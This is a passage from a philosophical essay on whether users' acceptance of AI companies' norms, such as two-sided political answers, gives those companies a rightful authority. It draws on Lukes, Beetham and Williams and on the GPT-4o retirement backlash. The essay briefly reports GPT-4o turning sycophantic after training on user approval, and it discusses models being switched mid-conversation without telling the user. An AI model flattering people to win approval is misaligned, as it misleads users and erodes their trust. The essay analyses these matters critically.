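Lukes starts from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who wrote about consent to capitalism. Gramsci thought that a group may profess one view and act on another. In normal times its members repeat a view borrowed from the people above them, and their own view shows only occasionally, when they act together. Lukes doesn't insist that a group has a view of its own, but he adopts Gramsci's advice to observe people in abnormal times, when the apparatus of power is weaker. Gramsci's example is the Church, which suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful. Lukes adds the Czechs in 1968, when the Communist government relaxed its controls for some months before Soviet-led troops invaded.

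Evidence of this kind can mislead. A Czech who spoke freely once censorship ended may have held the same opinions for years and kept quiet out of fear. In that case, the relaxation shows that coercion had silenced people, as Scott would expect, but not whether power had shaped their wants. In France, the revolutionaries were hostile to the Church, so Catholics went from the Church's power to the revolutionaries'.

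Lukes also looks for evidence in normal times, by asking what people do when they see a chance to leave a low position. In India, the sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes often rose within a generation or two by adopting Brahmin customs, including vegetarianism and abstinence from alcohol, although this was forbidden in theory. He called this Sanskritization. Lukes treats it as evidence against real agreement on the caste hierarchy, though he concedes that people who rise within a hierarchy seem to accept it. He replies that caste was supposed to be hereditary and unchangeable, so those who rose were acting against the doctrine they professed. His reply shows that they rejected their own place, but they may still have thought that somebody belonged at the bottom.

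Lukes finds the conversions of Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the caste system, more telling. At various times large numbers of them adopted Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality and offered an escape from caste discrimination. They had clearly stopped accepting their status by the time they converted. But the conversions don't show when they stopped, or what those who did not convert would have wanted.

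Nussbaum describes another case, from Andhra Pradesh in southern India. Poor women there had lived with malnutrition and unsafe water without protest, and began to press officials for improvements after women's groups gave them information and a place to talk. A sceptic could say that the organisers taught the women to be discontented. That objection has little force here because clean water is good for people on almost any account of their interests. It would be much stronger if the groups had discussed how a chatbot should describe a court ruling, where people's interests are less clear.

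### GPT-4o from rollback to retirement

AI users came closest to an abnormal time when OpenAI took away a model that many of them relied on. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Most people who used ChatGPT during that time experienced GPT-4o's manner without having chosen it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific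 test for sycophancy and went with the users' approval. By Sunday 27 April the company had changed its mind, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

The approval-training loop did produce flattery, at least in part, and people noticed within days. They probably noticed so quickly partly because the change was abrupt, so they could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. Users have no such comparison during the slow drift towards warmer models that Kirk and colleagues measured.

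On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from consumer accounts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in the closest GPT-5 model. GPT-5 was also meant to choose a model for people so that they did not face a confusing menu. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described this automatic choice as central to the protests that followed. According to Platformer, OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade.

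Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model, for example in their work, and about 27% described an attachment to it, often as a companion. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to make claims about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%). The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

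Sam Altman announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* noted that people without a subscription would have to pay $20 a month for it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users who had chosen GPT-4o protested again.

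On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more personality and more control over warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), partly because two weeks did not seem like plenty of notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on people who tried to recreate the model in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the planned date.

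The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome, describes a vigil on 28 February at which more than thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters. By October, a petition begun in April 2025 had 23,930 signatures. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

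### A real interest or a shaped want

The comparison with Prague is weaker than it first looks, because the Czech government loosened its control in 1968, whereas OpenAI used its control to replace one default with another. Its users were no freer of the company's influence in August 2025 than in July. The protests therefore show what people wanted when a company took away something it had supplied for fifteen months, but not what they would have wanted if it had never supplied it.

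They do show that people can have strong wants that they don't voice. Someone who had built a business around GPT-4o's habits had no reason to say so while the model was available. Whether such wants reflect people's real interests depends partly on why they had them. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. The table covers the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason. A post could count under two headings, so the shares total more than 100%.

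| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts | How OpenAI may have produced the want |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% | It made the model warm, and warmth increases attachment |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% | It made this style the default for over a year |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | Probably not, since the complaint is about OpenAI's conduct |
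| Lack of an equivalent replacement | 28.2% | It decided what the replacement would be like |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% | Probably not |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | It gave people a history that other models could not easily carry on |

The accounts posted about ten times each on average, so persistent campaigners have a large influence on these figures. Wu's results also depend on a model's interpretation of short, often cryptic posts.

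People who lost a tool that worked well for them lost something of value on any account of interests. The complaint about rights is also easy to take at face value, since it concerns who decides and OpenAI had no obvious way of instilling it. Attachment is harder to judge. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to a warm model as they came to like it less, with no discernible gain in health. If GPT-4o had the same effect, some of the grief in August 2025 came from a want that the product had created and that did users little good. But nobody randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, and some may have sought out a warm model because they were already lonely. Some users may also have benefited. ITHome cites a Forbes report that autistic users found the model helpful for sorting out and expressing their feelings.

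Under Lukes's test of relative autonomy, we would wait until the model's influence had faded and ask people again what they want. Eight months after GPT-4o's retirement, some people still wanted it back, though they were asking for less. According to ITHome, they first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to stop substituting other models, then to publish GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and finally to promise not to delete them. They kept wanting the model and only lowered their demands, unlike Elster's fox, which decides it doesn't want the grapes it can't reach. We know much less about the people who stopped posting. They may have got over an attachment that was bad for them, found another model they liked, or given up.

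In August 2025, Altman said it would be bad if users felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term well-being" (quoted in Storyboard18's *AI dangers*, 2025). OpenAI was bringing GPT-4o back for subscribers at the time, so it was selling people something that its chief executive suspected might harm some of them.

### The opening that few people took

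GPT-4o also offers evidence like the caste cases, because paying users could go back to it whenever they liked from August 2025 to February 2026. Only 0.1% of users did so on a given day, which OpenAI treated as a sign that people had moved on. A defender of the company could add that more users would have returned if GPT-4o had greatly shaped what they wanted.

Campaigners disputed the figure in a February 2026 petition, arguing that the system kept switching people to GPT-5, that they had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. Lukes counts only the opportunities people perceive, so a menu entry that many users never opened is a poor test of what they wanted. If 100 million people used ChatGPT each day, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people.

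The majority's behavior is more revealing. Willison remarks that before GPT-5 many users stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default. When the default changed, most of them stayed with the new one. They seemed to accept GPT-4o's manner and then its successor's, so their acceptance of either is weak evidence that they preferred it. Some were probably indifferent. Others may have been satisfied because OpenAI made its later models warmer in response to the protests, in which case the minority's complaints improved the product for people who had never complained.

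People protested about losing a personality, a tool and a choice. OpenAI did not change its rule on political answers at the same time, so none of this is direct evidence about the balance norm. But the case shows that most users can stay with a default without being attached to it, which is a reason to give less weight to users' silence about the balance norm as well.

In an earlier interruption, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. This time the company was not replacing one product with another, and similar people in neighbouring countries kept their access, so a researcher could have compared the two groups. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few Italians could have had settled expectations of how it should talk. Those who badly wanted access could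 also disguise their location.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also pay people to stop using AI assistants. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

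The design follows trials in which the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues had people deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Zhao and colleagues report that leaving social media in these trials could increase offline activity and improve people's sense of well-being. The method suits Lukes's question because chance decides who goes without the product, whereas the people we hear from in the GPT-4o protests chose to speak.

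People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and two weeks after the trial the difference was 0.16. They also reported more contact with others in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Only 7.7% of their written comments mentioned turning to other people for help instead of AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and someone who asks it for a recipe is unlikely to notice that she would otherwise have called her mother.

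This resembles the case of Gary's air more than most findings about AI do, since hardly anyone doubts that people have an interest in not being lonely, and users could easily miss the cause. The effect was small, though, and the evidence has weaknesses. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of those who abstained. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar estimates. About 19% of those who finished the two-week version had used AI at some point when they were not supposed to.

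Two weeks after the trial's abstainers were free to choose again, they reported using AI less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. If time away had brought out a hidden preference for using ChatGPT much less, the records should probably have shown it. The abstainers may have come to see themselves as lighter users without using it less, or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

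A critic can reply that the participants who went back to AI had returned to the same jobs and friends, who had been using it all along. A person might prefer that everyone in her office used AI less, and still go back to it because she would fall behind if she alone stopped. A trial in which people stop one at a time cannot detect this preference. Researchers would have to pay whole offices or groups of friends to stop together, then ask each person whether she would rather resume with the others or have nobody resume.

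The recruitment also excluded some of the people who matter most here, because everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would have refused, including many who protested over GPT-4o, are the most likely to have wants that the product shaped. Smaller studies observe people closely but have no comparison group. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed ten knowledge workers who kept diaries during four working days without language models. That can disrupt someone's work, but it is almost certainly too short to change what they expect from an AI system.

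Benton's doubt about how much power has to be withdrawn applies to all these studies. The participants in the larger trial stopped using AI but still remembered what it was like. Their loneliness fell more if they had held an account for longer, which suggests that long use has effects that persist after people stop, or that early adopters differ from later ones. Neither group told the researchers how they thought an assistant should discuss politics, so the trial cannot show whether a break from two-sided answers would change anyone's view of them.

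### Letting people talk it over

The women's groups in Andhra Pradesh point to another kind of evidence, in which people keep using the product but get information and a chance to discuss it. The most developed version is the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the topic in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey to see how far their views have moved.

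The briefing on the balance norm would state that OpenAI wrote the rule, explain what the company gains from it, and describe an answer that identified the weaker factual claim. If users still supported the norm after reading this, ignorance could not explain their support. If support fell sharply, many users had presumably accepted the norm because they did not know about it or had not thought about the alternative.

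The public exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI have run cannot provide this evidence, because neither company surveyed participants before and after they talked with each other. A deliberative poll would have its own weaknesses. Whoever writes the briefing affects what people conclude, and a company that paid for the poll would have an interest in how the briefing described its rule. Confident speakers may also sway a group. Researchers can check for this by comparing many groups and by surveying a second sample that does not deliberate.

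Even an honestly run deliberative poll measures what people think after a day or a weekend of discussion. If a user got her idea of fairness from years of AI answers that present both sides, she may judge the poll's briefing materials by that idea too. Deliberation is therefore better at revealing what people don't know than at undoing a habit of judgment.

### People who live with different norms

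Comparing people who use AIs with different norms would be the best evidence of what they would otherwise want, but it is the kind we have least of. Companies write different norms, but people choose between their products, so a difference between Claude and ChatGPT users may only reflect who prefers which. When GPT-4o returned in August 2025, subscribers could choose the old model and free users could not. But subscribers probably already used ChatGPT more and cared about it more, which alone could explain any difference in their attitudes.

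*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito 2025) compares how people in different cultures reacted to the same sudden switch to GPT-5. This design keeps the company's action the same and varies the population, the reverse of Crenson's comparison of Gary and East Chicago. If two cultures reacted differently to losing GPT-4o, that would show that a company's power is not the only thing that shapes what people want from AI, but it would not show how much of either group's reaction the company had caused.

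The trial by Kirk and colleagues is closer to Crenson's design because similar people used different versions of one model, but none of them chose between rules.

### An East Chicago for the balance norm

Crenson wanted to know whether people minded dirty air and whether they would make an issue of it. A similar study of the balance norm should keep the trials' random assignment but add what they lack, a real chance for people to object, and see whether they take it.

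Suppose a foundation offers students at sixty colleges a free AI assistant, with the same underlying model everywhere, and randomly assigns the colleges to three groups of twenty. Assigning whole colleges is better than assigning individual students because an issue can spread only among people who talk to each other, as students at a college do.

1. In the first group, the assistant follows the balance norm, and nobody draws attention to it.
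2. In the second, the assistant says when one side's factual claims are much weaker, but stays two-sided on questions of value. Nobody draws attention to this either.
3. In the third, students see both versions when they sign up, learn how they differ and have to pick one. They can switch at any time.

The third group corresponds to East Chicago, with several suppliers and no dominant one. It provides the study's best estimate of what students would want without a company's default. Every college holds a meeting each term where students can propose changes to the assistant, and the foundation commits to carrying out whatever they vote for. The researchers record whether anyone brings up the political rule without being asked.

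At the end of the year, students in all three groups use both versions, clearly labelled, for a month. Each student then chooses which version to keep for the following year, with neither preselected. Twenty colleges per group should be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, assuming 50 students per college, a fifth of whom drop out, and only slight similarity between students at the same college. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers, for the share of students who choose the balance norm.

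| Balance norm all year | Weaker claims identified all year | Free choice all year | What the critic should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 64% | 66% | The default made no detectable difference, and she was wrong about its influence |
| 80% | 45% | 65% | Each default made its own style more popular, including the one she favours |
| 80% | 65% | 65% | The balance default increased acceptance, and the alternative did not |

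The first result would count most clearly against her. It would suggest that the students liked balance for reasons unrelated to the year's default, and that a company whose rule suits them is lucky in Barry's sense. The second and third would support her claim about influence but also limit it, because in both, 65% of the students who had chosen freely all along wanted the balance norm. The default would account for 15 of the 80 percentage points of acceptance in the first group, or a little under a fifth.

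She also needs evidence of harm. Before the trial, specialists from across the political spectrum would pick factual disputes in which they agree that one side's claims are much weaker. At the end, the students would answer questions about these disputes. If those who had lived with the balance norm did as well as the others, she would have to drop the claim that the norm keeps people from learning which side is weaker, even if the norm had made them more content with two-sided answers.

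The meetings provide the evidence closest to the Gary case. If students in the first group never raised the political rule while those in the third often did, the single default would seem to have kept the issue from arising. If the rule came up equally often in every group, she could not conclude that the default had kept it from arising. She would have to commit to these interpretations, and to the smallest difference she would count as important, before seeing the data.

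The critic could also object that all three groups had already learned to want balance from years of using ChatGPT. To test this, the researchers should record how much each student had used AI before, and compare those who had used it least with the rest. If the light users wanted balance just as much, the critic could still claim that OpenAI exercised power over students alongside newspapers and schools. But she could no longer say that students would have wanted something else if OpenAI had written a different rule.

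## Whether shaped acceptance can give rightful authority

Suppose someone ran the college trial and 80% of students who had lived with the balance norm for a year wanted to keep it, compared with 65% of those who had chosen freely all along. OpenAI would then have good reason to think that its default produces some of users' acceptance of the norm. It could still argue that this acceptance entitles it to keep setting the norm for them.

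Whether that follows depends on what acceptance contributes to a right to decide. Perhaps legitimacy is simply acceptance, and 80% acceptance is enough to establish it. Perhaps acceptance is only evidence that an arrangement is justified. Or perhaps it counts only if people came to it in the right way.

### What an AI company claims a right to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of authority: morally justified coercion, the capacity to impose duties on others, and the right to rule. An AI company claims much less of each than a state does. OpenAI cannot jail a user who dislikes the balance norm, and she has no duty to believe a two-sided answer. But the company claims a right to decide how its assistant will answer millions of people who have no vote in that decision.

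Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that companies govern people when they set, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. His examples include social media companies that police speech or determine what information people see. He thinks such power would be a concern even if those who held it had justified aims, because one-way control over others is in tension with people's freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together. On this view, a company needs a right to decide as well as a good norm.

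### If acceptance is all there is

The sociologist Max Weber held that power is legitimate when the people involved believe it is. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Later social scientists concluded that rulers become legitimate by persuading people that they are. On that view, Beetham remarks, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations, not because anything was wrong with their rule.

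The college trial shows what this view implies. In one invented result, 80% of students chose the balance norm after living with it for a year, but only 45% did so after a year with an assistant that identified the weaker claims. The foundation running the trial would have majority support for opposite rules at different colleges, only because it had imposed each rule first. On this view, it could acquire a right to impose any norm that most people would get used to.

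Even if Weber was only describing how power works, not saying who deserves it, Beetham thinks his definition fails, because a researcher who only reports what people believe cannot explain why they stop believing it. Beetham would instead ask whether people's beliefs justify the arrangement. For example, he argues that the British electoral system lost legitimacy as parties' shares of seats diverged from their shares of votes, although people valued representation as much as before. This loss began before people publicly acknowledged it.

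The same could happen to the balance norm. Suppose people accept two-sided answers because they think the evidence on most political questions is divided. If the evidence on a question becomes one-sided, the norm loses that justification for that question, even if users keep accepting the answers without complaint.

### Beetham's three conditions

Beetham replaces Weber's definition with three conditions and gives the failure of each its own name. An arrangement can meet each condition to varying degrees.

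| Condition | Failure | What it would mean for the balance norm |
|---|---|---|
| The powerful follow established rules | Illegitimacy | OpenAI would fail if it set the norm in breach of the law |
| Beliefs that both sides share can justify those rules | Legitimacy deficit | OpenAI can appeal to the belief that a maker decides what its product does, but people may also believe that no company should decide what counts as political balance |
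| The less powerful express consent through their actions | Delegitimation, when they withdraw it | Users sign up and keep using the product, and some protest or leave |

The third condition does not depend on people's motives. Someone who swears loyalty or signs a contract out of self-interest still takes on a commitment. A user who signs up to ChatGPT for convenience therefore consents to a service, but it would be a stretch to treat signing up as approval of OpenAI's right to decide how the service discusses politics. Beetham adds that what counts as consent depends on a society's conventions, and that individualist societies link it to a choice between alternatives. By that convention, signing up expresses less consent when rival products behave similarly.

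These conditions improve on Weber's, but they don't deal fully with acceptance that a company has shaped. OpenAI could satisfy the second condition with beliefs that its own product had spread. Beetham expects researchers to study how a system of power reproduces the beliefs that support it, but he judges legitimacy by a society's own standards and leaves it to philosophers to judge those standards.

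### If acceptance is evidence

A more modest defender of OpenAI would say that users' contentment is evidence that the norm is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people would be to accept a bad norm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think a norm is as likely to be good as bad. If 80% of users would be content with a good norm and 40% with a bad one, meeting one contented user raises the chance that the norm is good from 50% to 67%. But if people get used to almost anything, the figures might be 90% and 80%, and meeting a contented user would raise the chance only to 53%. Asking more users would help only if the company knew how much contentment a bad norm would have produced.

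On this view, the more a company has shaped people's acceptance, the less value that acceptance has. In the college trial, the 65% among students who chose freely is better evidence than the 80%, and it is still a majority. OpenAI could fairly cite it in favour of the norm.

Users' acceptance would be harder to cite in favour of OpenAI's right to decide. If a man repaints his neighbour's fence without asking and she likes the colour, she has a reason to keep it, but he has not acquired a right to choose the next one. OpenAI could say that users who like its past decisions have reason to trust its judgement. That is a reasonable argument for consulting OpenAI, but the company gains a right to decide only if users hand the decision over, and most of them have never considered doing so.

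### Williams's principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, treats it as an axiom that might does not imply right. If a state coerces people and tells them that they would be wrong to fight back, it owes each of them a justification, and its ability to coerce them is not one. Because a state can also drill people into accepting its power, Williams adopts what he calls the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

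Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets this as a rule against circular reasoning. If a ruler's power created people's acceptance of it, then citing that acceptance to justify the power is using the power to justify itself.

Applying the principle therefore does not require an account of real interests. A critic who applies it to the balance norm has to show only that OpenAI's power produced users' acceptance. She can leave open whether users would be better off with verdicts, what they would want if they were informed, and which of their preferences deserves more weight.

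Showing that still requires a relevant counterfactual. Newey explains in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams asks whether people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force. A critic of OpenAI has to ask what users would have accepted without its default, so she needs the same evidence as before, though she has to prove less with it.

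Using people's acceptance to justify the power that produced it is just as circular when no one is coerced. Williams was writing about states, and in Aytac's example of indoctrination through compulsory schooling, the state can penalise parents who keep their children at home. OpenAI does not force anyone to use ChatGPT. But if a company won people's approval through flattery and then cited that approval to justify its right to decide, it would be citing an effect of its own power.

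Extending the principle in this way has a drawback, because, as Aytac points out, power can produce acceptance without dominating the person who accepts. Some people accept a state's justification because the state's power over a third group matters to their own identity. Similarly, a user might approve of a strict refusal rule mainly because she enjoys seeing it frustrate people she dislikes. The company's power produced her approval without dominating her. Aytac would narrow the principle so that it applies only to cases of domination. For questions about a company's right to decide, the wider version seems better, provided critics remember that acceptance can fail the test without anybody having been wronged.

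### What counts as "produced by"

Williams calls his principle sound but admits that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. "Produced" can be read in at least three ways.

On the narrowest reading, acceptance fails to give rightful authority only if power is the sole reason for it. Aytac quotes a passage from Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that uses those words. Few ChatGPT users would fail this test, since most could give another reason for liking two-sided answers. On the broadest reading, acceptance fails if power contributed to it at all. That would rule out almost everything people accept from an institution they deal with regularly.

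The most useful reading lies between these. On this reading, acceptance fails if the person would not have given it without the power in question. In the college trial, about 15 of the 80 percentage points of support would fail. Nobody could identify the students whose acceptance failed, but the company would know roughly how much of the support it should stop citing.

This reading goes wrong when several companies have the same default. Each can say that its users would have learned to accept the norm from a rival, so its own power made no difference. All of them could then cite acceptance they had jointly produced. A critic should therefore ask what people would have accepted if none of the companies had used that default.

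### What remains when the support is gone

If OpenAI can't cite its users' acceptance, it has lost one argument for its right to decide, but it may have others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an instrumentalist theory, which bases an authority's legitimacy on its success in getting people to carry out duties they already have. A company that stops its model from helping with a scam has a defence of roughly this kind, because people already have a duty not to defraud others. This defence does not depend on the scammer's acceptance, so it still applies if that acceptance proves worthless.

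No duty backs the balance norm, since nobody is obliged to hear both sides of a court ruling. OpenAI's right to set this norm therefore depends more on acceptance than its right to refuse help with fraud does.

The norm itself may still be good. A company can get people to accept a sensible rule as easily as a foolish one, and the balance norm may serve some users well even if they accept it only out of habit. To show that the norm is bad, the critic would have to return to her claims about interests, which require a value premise.

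The critic also gains no right to replace it. She may have better reasons than the company, but users have not chosen her either. If OpenAI adopted her preferred rule and users grew used to it, the same objection would apply to their acceptance.

### The reply that all upbringing shapes wants

A defender of OpenAI could object that outside influences always shape what people accept. Parents, teachers and newspapers all affect what people approve of, so a principle that discounts shaped acceptance would imply that no authority is rightful.

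Williams agrees that our political convictions come largely from historical conditions and from an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests, but he doesn't think we should discard them for that, since we would be left with none or with someone else's. His principle is narrower than the objection assumes, because it concerns only acceptance that comes from the same power that people are accepting. A woman who learned from her grandmother to hear both sides can use that lesson to judge ChatGPT without circular reasoning, because nobody is using her acceptance to justify her grandmother.

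Children's acceptance of their parents' authority is a better test, because parents clearly do produce it. But we usually base parents' authority on children's need for care, not on their approval, and we expect it to fade as they grow up. So the principle doesn't undermine parents' authority, because that authority didn't depend on children's acceptance.

States that teach their citizens to value democracy are a harder case. Williams's earlier remark about a "sole reason" suggests asking whether a citizen has other reasons for her belief. If she discovers that it came from school, she can look for other reasons, and she will probably find some, such as wanting to be able to remove bad governments. Someone who has got used to the balance norm can do the same. She may find that she would rather weigh political claims herself, in which case her acceptance no longer depends only on habit. She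 may also find no reason for the norm except that she is used to it.

### When shaping becomes domination

Lukes raises the same worry against his own view. Much of what we take to be true, right and good comes from the culture we grew up in, so he asks when the shaping of beliefs and preferences amounts to domination. He considers two existing answers and finds neither adequate.

Weber defined domination as the probability that people will obey a command. His definition includes sports teams and families in which everyone benefits. The political theorist Ian Shapiro limited domination to the illegitimate exercise of power. Lukes replies that if legitimacy depends on prevailing beliefs, Shapiro's definition leaves out people who regard those who dominate them as legitimate. Williams's principle addresses this problem.

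Lukes's own answer, which borrows a phrase from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, is that power over people becomes domination when it makes them less free to live as their nature and judgement dictate. It can do this by censoring information, treating adults as children, encouraging errors of reasoning, or hiding where people's beliefs and desires come from. A company that led users to think its political defaults were simply how computers talk would be doing the last of these in a small way. A company that explained its defaults and made them easy to change would still shape users' expectations, but with little effect on their freedom to judge.

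Lukes's test goes further than Williams's because it can identify a wrong. But applying the test requires someone to say what a person's judgement would dictate if nobody were distorting it, which raises the disputes about real interests again.

### Persuasion by published reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reasons for many of their norms. If a user reads OpenAI's case for the balance norm and is convinced, the company has caused her to accept the norm, but in a way most people would call legitimate.

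Lukes could not decide in 1974 whether rational persuasion is a form of power. He was inclined to say yes, because A causes B to think something that B would not otherwise have thought, but also no, because B accepts A's reasons autonomously, so the reasons, or B's acceptance of them, seem responsible for the change. He saw a contradiction here between causality and autonomy and no way to resolve it.

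Even without resolving this question, a company such as OpenAI can find out whether it may cite the acceptance of users it has persuaded. It could ask whether the same reasons would have convinced them coming from somebody with no power over the product. If a user would have found the argument just as good on a student's blog, the argument persuaded her and the company's position added nothing. If she agrees only because the assistant she relies on repeats the argument whenever politics comes up, the company's power helped produce her agreement, even if the argument is sound.

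An AI system makes the difference harder to see. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders gained their advantage by making more checkable claims, and people mostly could not tell which were true. Someone who gives in to a large number of claims has heard reasons but has not been able to weigh them. A short document that readers can take away and discuss with others leaves them freer than a long conversation with the company's own model.

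A company that cites fairness and trust but leaves out its wish to avoid bad publicity gives true reasons, but not everything readers need to judge its choices. OpenAI did mention its legal and reputational risks in the 2025 Model Spec, and to that extent readers could allow for its motives.

### Overriding users for their own good

So far the company has been giving people what they accept. It might instead decide that users are wrong about their interests and overrule them. The maker of the Spanish assistant, for example, could switch the learner from praise to correction against her wishes because it thinks she will be glad later.

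Lukes's two answers from 1974 lead to different judgements. On the answer he adopted, the company has power over the learner only until she recognises that correction is in her real interest, which would justify the switch if she comes to recognise it. But this answer sets no deadline, so the company could overrule her for years while it waited for her to agree. Her agreement might also be worth little, because a year of enforced correction could give her a taste for correction just as a year of praise gave her a taste for praise. To respect Lukes's safeguard, the company would have to say in advance when it will return the choice to her, and then offer her both versions with neither preselected.

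On the other answer, people have a real interest in their own autonomy, so control that they resist cannot be in their real interests. The learner could then tell the company to restore the praise, and the company's theory of language teaching would be irrelevant. This does not mean that a company must supply whatever people ask for, because declining to supply something is different from controlling the person who wants it. A teacher who refuses to praise bad work leaves her pupil free to find another teacher. The company moves closer to control if it makes the change secretly, or if the learner can't leave without losing a year of records.

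Neither answer makes it easy to justify a lasting override on a matter of taste or politics. A brief override is easier to defend when someone's health is at stake. ChatGPT's practice of switching models during a sensitive conversation may be an example, since OpenAI can ask the user afterwards whether she minds. Lukes notes that people can consent to power and still resent how it is exercised. A user might be glad that OpenAI takes care with people in distress and still object that it didn't tell her it had switched models.

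Refusals that protect other people are a separate matter. A company that won't help a woman harass her former husband is protecting him, not acting for her own good, and the harm to him is enough to justify the refusal to her.

### Remedies without a verdict on interests

Companies can improve the standing of their users' acceptance without deciding what is good for anyone, through disclosure, real alternatives and participation.

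Disclosure is the easiest step. When a user first asks about a disputed political question, the assistant could tell her that a company rule produces two-sided answers and show her how to change them. Lazar thinks that governing power must also be public in a stronger sense, so that reasonably competent members of the community can work out whether those who govern have the right to do so, and not just feel that they understand. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page document on risks, but did not reveal what data it had trained the model on. Similarly, people can learn from a published rule what the company wants its model to do, but not why the model gave a particular answer. The failed warnings in the writing experiments also suggest that disclosure may not undo an influence.

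Real alternatives help more because they show what people choose when they know more than the company's default. A settings menu helps if users can see sample answers before they choose. Rival products help only if they behave differently and people can switch without losing their history. An alternative that costs $20 a month or takes an evening to set up will mostly attract people who already cared. Even when the alternatives are good, the company still sets the rule for everyone who does not choose.

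Participation addresses that by letting people help decide the default itself. The public input exercises so far have been advisory. A binding vote would come closer to giving the company a right to apply the result, but voters who had known only one kind of answer would still be influenced by what they were used to. They should therefore hear about the rule and try the alternatives before voting. Someone would also have to decide who could vote: subscribers, all users, or everyone whose politics the answers may affect.

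A company might prefer to hand the decision to independent experts. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who edited Williams's book, describes Williams's response to a similar idea about humanitarian intervention. Williams imagined an organisation with wise and respected leaders, limitless money from billionaires and enough force to face down any state. The only difficulty left would be whom it answered to. If it answered to governments, politics would return, and "the moral consciousness of humankind" was not a plausible answer. A board of experts on AI norms would have the same difficulty, and if the company could dismiss its members, the board would answer to the company.

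People can vote without agreeing about their interests, or even about the norm. For Williams, a political decision does not mean that the losing side was wrong, only that it lost. A user who voted against the balance norm could still think it a bad rule, accept that the company may apply it for now, and campaign to change it at the next vote.
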